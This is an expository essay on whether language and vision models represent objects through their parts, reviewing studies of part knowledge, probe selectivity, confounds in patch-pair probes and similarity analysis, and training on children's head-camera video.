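A model can know how a sentence divides into phrases without knowing what an egg consists of. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) tested what models know about the parts of 100 familiar things, including eggs, trees and flashlights.

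The researchers asked three people to sketch each thing as a graph, with its parts as nodes and labelled arrows for relations such as "part of", "above", "surrounds" and "requires". The graph for a tree might show that the trunk is above the roots. They then added relations that follow from these, such as that the roots are below the trunk. This gave 11,720 statements, of which 6,894 were true. Two models judged whether each statement was true.

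| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rules broken (%) | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 70.3 |
| Macaw | 59.5 | 19.2 | 79.3 |

Neither model did much better than the 59% accuracy that answering "true" every time would have given, and GPT-3 did worse. Both were more accurate on "part of", the relation that defines a part-whole hierarchy, than on spatial relations such as "above" and "behind", which describe how the parts are arranged. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because people write down "part of" relations more often.

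The third column measures consistency, regardless of whether the answers are correct:

share of rules broken = rules broken / rules that apply

One rule, for example, is that a model that accepts that the shell surrounds the yolk must not also accept that the yolk surrounds the shell. One of the models accepted both statements. Other rules require that if A is above B, then B is below A, and that if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

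Macaw's lower figure makes it seem more consistent than it was. Because it answered "true" much more often than GPT-3, a very large number of rules of the last kind applied to its answers, and it broke only 10% of those. When each of the four kinds of rule counts equally, the figures are 48% for GPT-3 and 35% for Macaw.

Gu and colleagues corrected the answers by passing the models' confidence in each statement to a separate program, which looked for the most probable set of answers that broke no rules. Accuracy rose by 16 to 20 percentage points, so the models' confidence contained more information about parts than their individual answers did, although the consistency came from the program.

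Gu and colleagues found only 80 contradictions between different people's sketches, for example over whether a guitar's neck is part of its fingerboard or the reverse. Comparing people with the models this way isn't quite fair, because people drew all the relations on one page with a diagram to guide them, while the models judged each statement separately and without a picture. People who had to answer hundreds of such questions one at a time might also contradict themselves.

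Both models date from 2022 or earlier, so these figures aren't evidence that language models in 2026 lack coherent knowledge of parts. Even a much better score today wouldn't show what kind of knowledge it reflected.

### Knowing that a bicycle has wheels

A model could answer every question about bicycles correctly without representing a bicycle in terms of its wheels. It might have stored "a wheel is part of a bicycle" as a separate fact that it doesn't use when processing the word "bicycle" in other contexts.

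There are good reasons to think that producing correct sentences about parts could amount to knowing about them. The graphs in Gu and colleagues' study have much the same form as Palmer's networks of wholes and parts. If a model's answers fit such a graph and are consistent with what it implies, the model has much of the information that a structural description contains. People also learn about many parts from words alone. Someone who has only read about heart valves can still work out what happens when one leaks.

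Predicting text may also require connecting facts about an object's parts. Stories and repair manuals describe what happens when a bicycle's tyre goes flat, its chain slips off or a thief takes its front wheel. A model could memorise these consequences separately, but representing how the parts fit together would help it predict many of them at once.

The inconsistent answers about eggs, however, show that a model can get some facts about parts right without a coherent representation of how the parts fit together. In people, too, knowledge about parts is separate from perception. Many people recognise a bicycle instantly but would struggle to say which tubes of the frame meet at the pedals. A true sentence about wheels contains almost no information about the shapes and relations that Biederman's theory depends on.

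The sentence is also about bicycles in general, but researchers can use text to test whether a model assigns a particular wheel to a particular bicycle. A story might say that Anna's bicycle has a buckled front wheel and Ben's has a loose saddle, and that they then swap front wheels. A model that keeps track of the parts should predict that Ben's bicycle now wobbles and that his saddle is still loose. A model that only associates Anna with the buckled wheel would wrongly predict that her bicycle still wobbles.

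Knowing a sentence such as "a bicycle has wheels" is not the same as representing a bicycle through its parts. But if a model had a coherent set of such facts and used them in its predictions, it would have something close to a structural description, without the shapes. Researchers could test for that use by finding the direction in a model's embedding of "bicycle" that encodes having wheels, removing it while the model is running, and checking whether predictions about punctures and rolling change while those about price and colour stay the same.

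## What probes, pictures and similarity scores can show

Much of the evidence that transformers represent parts and wholes comes from probes, maps of patch similarity and scores that compare a network with people. Any of these can make a network seem more human-like than it is. Researchers can guard against most of these errors with fairly simple checks, but studies often skip some of the checks.

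### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from them rather than what the network represents. For example, if each embedding identifies its word, a probe trained to label parts of speech can memorise that "wheel" is a noun, even if the network does not represent nouns at all.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so "wheel" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising. They subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task:

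selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The table gives their results for probes on ELMo, the older language model in which Hewitt and Manning also found trees.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

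The largest probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so we can learn very little about ELMo from its extra accuracy. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably make them more selective.

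*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for hardly resembling language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but keeps one label throughout a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe reached 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the probes, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels measure only the probe, because an embedding that identifies the word also makes its random label easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the embeddings, which accounts for both accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

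Control tasks are harder to design for images than for text, because words recur exactly and image patches rarely do. One option would be to cluster similar patches and give each cluster a random label. Running the probe on an untrained network is a useful separate test of how much the probe's accuracy depends on the network's training.

A probe can be highly selective and still rely on a clue that merely accompanies the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the property itself.

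### Pairs of patches that lie close together

The most obvious clue for a same-object probe is the distance between the two patches. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 200 pairs of patches, and in half the pairs, both patches come from the same object.

| Pair | Close together | Far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | 80 | 20 |
| Different objects | 30 | 70 |

The rule "near means same" is right for the 80 close pairs on one object and the 70 distant pairs on different objects. It scores 150 out of 200, or 75%, without using any information about objects. A probe could easily learn this rule, because the embeddings contain information about position.

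The researcher can remove the distance clue by keeping equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at each distance. She keeps 30 of the 80 close same-object pairs to match the 30 close different-object pairs, and 20 of the 70 distant different-object pairs to match the 20 distant same-object pairs. The distance rule is now right for 50 of the remaining 100 pairs, no better than guessing, so a probe that does better must be using something else.

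Sorting pairs into "close" and "far" is too coarse for a real experiment, because same-object pairs may still be nearer within each group. Narrower distance bands solve this. The researcher also has to match the probe's training pairs by distance. Otherwise the probe may learn to rely on distance and then fail the matched test, even if the embeddings contain better information. These precautions are worthwhile because Singal found that the probe's same-object probability falls with distance.

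Matching discards half the pairs in this example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a method that keeps all the data. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful information. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases.

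For patches, the equivalent would be to shuffle the "same" and "different" labels among pairs the same distance apart. In the example above, a control probe trained on the shuffled labels could reach 75%, so a real probe that scored 90% would be 15 percentage points better than the control.

Both methods remove only the clue the researcher thought of. Two patches of a red car are also similar in colour and show the same kind of thing. In a picture of identical red cars, those clues can't be used to tell the cars apart, but the cars still differ in position.

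### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Suppose a direction in a network's embeddings separates bicycle wheels from pram wheels, and researchers think the network uses it to restore a hidden patch. If they move a bicycle's embeddings to the pram side, the network should fill the patch with a piece of pram wheel. A grey smudge would not confirm the prediction, because many kinds of damage could cause one. The swaps in the boards experiment met this standard.

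Such a test is more convincing if a change of the same size in a random direction has much less effect, and if the intended change leaves unrelated outputs, such as the colour of the road, unaffected.

Even if an edit doesn't change the output, the network may still use the information, because later layers can restore the original value, as they did on the boards. Researchers can check for this by running the probe on the layers after the edit. If the original value has returned, they need to edit all the relevant patches together or repeat the edit at each layer.

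A change in the output can also mislead if the edit produces an embedding the network would never produce itself. Transformers usually rescale their embeddings to a standard size at every layer. For example, an embedding of length 5 might have a component of 1 along the wheel direction, with everything else in it having a length of 4.9. If a researcher raises the wheel component to 10, the total length grows to 11.1, and scaling it back to 5 shrinks everything else to 2.2. The researcher meant to change one property but has also weakened all the others by more than half.

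Taking the new value from another real picture avoids such extremes, but it can still produce strange combinations, such as a patch that the network represents as both a pram wheel and part of a bicycle.

The probe's direction can encode more than one property. Wheels are usually near the ground, so a direction that separates wheels from other parts may partly encode "low in the picture". Moving a patch's representation along that direction would change both the wheel information and the height information. To separate the two, the researchers could train the probe on pictures that show wheels at many heights.

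### Parts that carry information about the whole

Attention mixes information between patches from the first layer onwards, so the embedding of a patch on a bird's beak may also describe the wing. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this leakage. They trained linear probes to predict the features of one part, such as the colour of the wing, from the embeddings of another, such as the head. They then calculated

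part specificity = precision using the right part − precision using the wrong parts

Low specificity doesn't prove leakage, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. For comparison, the researchers also blocked attention between the parts, so that each was encoded alone. Precision runs from 0 to 1.

| Network | Birds: in context | Birds: part alone | Faces: in context | Faces: part alone |
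|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On faces, where wearing a hat has little to do with smiling, encoding each part alone made its representation about 4 to 15 times as specific. With the normal flow of attention, the wrong part of a face predicted a feature almost as well as the right one. Encoding parts alone made less difference for birds, and only a slight difference for MAE. The comparison is imperfect because the probes read a summary token for each isolated part but an average of the patches for each part in context.

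Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, examined classifiers that explain their answers by attributing some of the evidence to each part of a picture. Encoding each part alone reduced the accuracy of five such classifiers at naming bird species by 33 to 82 percentage points. Some of this drop occurred because the classifiers had never processed isolated parts. After retraining, one classifier recovered from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%, but three stayed far below their original accuracy.

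Tomczyk and colleagues also removed parts from the pictures themselves. With the other parts gone, the evidence credited to a part changed by

Σ |evidence with other parts removed − evidence in full picture| / Σ |evidence in full picture|

where the sums run over the parts. This was between 8% and 52% for the five classifiers. When the researchers instead removed the part itself, between 62% and 108% of its evidence remained, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. A plain patch is an unusual thing to find on a bird, and could have caused these effects by itself. The researchers therefore filled the gaps in three ways, with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise, and found heavy leakage with all three.

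A part's own patches can still contain nearly everything a classifier needs. Using a frozen DINOv2 network, Tomczyk and colleagues trained one classifier on parts in context, which scored 89.9%, and another on isolated parts, which scored 89.2%. Leakage therefore means that a probe may be using information from outside the part, even if the embedding also contains information about the part itself.

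A part-whole hierarchy requires some leakage, because a patch of wheel can't represent "the front wheel of this bicycle" without information from outside the patch. The patch's embedding therefore doesn't describe the wheel alone. A probe that identifies wheels on both a bicycle and a pram may be relying on information about the whole vehicle and where its wheels usually are.

Researchers can test whether a transformer's representation of a wheel depends on the rest of the vehicle by encoding the wheel with and without its surroundings, or by replacing it with a wheel from another vehicle. Tomczyk and colleagues made such swaps with birds and other fine-grained categories, using their own classifier, which encodes parts in isolation. The classifier matched the new part to the category it came from in 57 to 80% of cases and to the original category in at most 0.5%. The same swap in an ordinary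 transformer would show how much a part's representation depends on the whole around it.

### Coloured maps and the choice of layer

Many papers illustrate a network's features with a coloured picture in which a dog's head might be green and its legs purple. Researchers make these pictures with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the patches' embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each patch's values along the first three directions set the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour.

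Such a picture shows three dimensions out of several hundred or more. If the embeddings vary more with lighting than with parts, the parts may not appear in the picture, even though a probe could find them. The picture can also exaggerate small differences, because researchers usually stretch each direction to fill its full colour range. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 9 along the first direction and 0.1 along the third. A typical difference along the third is about a tenth as large as one along the first, but after stretching it looks just as strong.

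The amount of variation a feature causes in the embeddings is also a poor guide to how well the network has learned it. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), some features can influence a representation more than others, which distorts any measure that is sensitive to variance.

Researchers often choose pictures to print from the layer and stage of processing where the parts look clearest. It would be fairer to select the photographs at random, use the same settings for all of them and include maps from an untrained network, since colours and positions in the photograph may be enough to produce smooth regions there too.

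Choosing the best layer can also inflate a score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at all 24 layers of a network, and chance makes each measurement vary by about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 24 measurements will be about 74% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of pictures and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this inflation.

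Even without random error, the best layer can depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A claim that parts are clearest in a lower layer than wholes is therefore more convincing if it holds for several measures and the paper reports results for every layer.

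### Similarity scores that are high for the wrong reason

A common way of comparing a network with a brain is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show both of them the same pictures and calculate, for each system, how different its responses to every pair of pictures are. They then correlate the two sets of differences:

similarity score = correlation over all pairs (i, j) of d_network(i, j) and d_brain(i, j)

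Representational similarity analysis can compare very different systems because it doesn't match units in the network to places in the brain. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is also a weakness. For example, a network could ignore the objects in a picture and respond only to the position of a small dot that someone has added.

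| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | Distance between the dots |
|---|---|---|
| Human face, animal face | 0.2 | 1 |
| Animal face, chair | 0.8 | 4 |
| Human face, chair | 0.9 | 5 |

The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so the columns' rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the network has learned nothing about faces or chairs.

Dujmović and colleagues added a single pixel to every picture in a collection with ten categories, in a place that depended on the category, and trained convolutional networks to name the categories. The networks learned to rely on the pixel, and were almost always right when it was present and close to chance when it wasn't. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the differences between categories in a normally trained network. The similarity score between that network and the one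 trained with the pixels was then nearly as high as it could be. When the distances were unrelated to those differences, the score was much lower.

A second version of the experiment used recordings from macaque brains and replaced the pixel with a small white square. A network that relied on the square matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

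Because these placements were tailored to the results and might seem unlikely to arise by accident, the researchers used only the tree of categories in their last experiment. They put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for inanimate objects, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. By this score, the resulting networks were as similar to the human brain as a normally trained network was. The score fell when they placed the pixels randomly.

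This last result matters most for claims about hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so the pictures themselves already contain a tree of similarities. A network that uses any one of these properties may therefore have the same tree as a brain that uses another.

The experiments show that a high similarity score can be misleading, but they don't show that confounds in the pictures explain the published matches between networks and brains. They also used convolutional networks trained on labels, not self-supervised transformers. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that confounds affect other methods of analysis too, so they can also affect methods that predict brain activity from a network's layers.

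They propose comparing the systems on more varied pictures and running experiments that change one property at a time. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* also recommends altering images to remove the confounds. The visual anagrams do something similar for shape by keeping the pieces of a picture and changing only their arrangement.

Similarity scores can also miss real differences. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) created artificial data for two brain areas and varied how alike their responses were, but the similarity scores stayed flat. In another simulation, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that responses irrelevant to the task swamped the relevant ones. It proposes comparing only the dimensions the two systems use to make decisions.

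When the same pictures are used for training and testing, a program that identifies categories from brain activity can learn to recognise responses to particular pictures instead. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) reports that this inflated the accuracy of the best-performing programs most and also biased similarity scores calculated from their errors. Keeping all responses to a picture in either the training set or the test set avoids this problem.

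### Photographs that people have framed

Self-supervised learning uses no labels, but its training pictures still reflect human decisions about what counts as an object. A photographer taking a picture of a bicycle puts it near the centre and steps back until it fits. Someone who assembles a collection may then leave out photographs with no clear subject.

Cropping adds to this. If a bicycle fills most of a photograph, two crops will usually both show some of it, so matching them rewards the network for representing the bicycle. In an unplanned view of a kitchen, one crop may show the kettle and the other the sink, which is the kind of mismatch Hinton objected to. Aniraj and colleagues note that objects which often appear together can become entangled in the features of self-supervised networks, and that making the crops overlap more reduces this.

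*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) trained networks on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, so nobody had composed the images. Three young children wore the cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 31 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) had already used these recordings to train networks. Orhan and Lake compared several training methods and transformer sizes, and tested the trained networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects and labelling regions.

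The table gives the average score of transformers trained with DINO, relative to one trained on all 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score (%) |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| Head cameras, all three children | 70.2 |
| Head camera, one child (194 hours) | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
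| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

Networks can evidently learn a good deal about objects without carefully framed photographs. The comparison may understate how well the head-camera networks learned, because several of the tests used curated photographs, including ImageNet's.

However, the head-camera networks focused less on objects and more on the background and simple features such as contours. Their maps of an object's location often extended into its neighbours. Framing may not be the reason, because networks trained on small portions of ImageNet had a similar weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds to separate the objects from the backgrounds.

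Orhan and Lake also trained a network to complete the lower half of a picture from the upper half. When trained on one child's video, it usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but had trouble with finer details, such as plausible legs for a dog. A network trained on ImageNet was much better at these details. This is a hint that parts are harder to learn from everyday video than whole objects, though the study didn't test parts separately.

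Their experiment still involves some human choices. The children decided where to turn their heads and what to pick up, which partly determined how the video was framed. DINO still relied on crops, though Orhan and Lake compare cropping to the way the eye sees only a small area sharply. MAE, which doesn't have to match crops, did worst of the three training methods they compared. The recordings amount to only about 40 days of waking life, so more video might narrow the gap with ImageNet.

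These results don't show whether the networks bind patches or reuse parts. Researchers could test this by running the same-object probe on them, with patch pairs matched for distance, and comparing them with networks trained on an equal number of ordinary photographs. If the grouping largely disappeared without those photographs, the way people take photographs would partly explain the objects that researchers have found in DINO.
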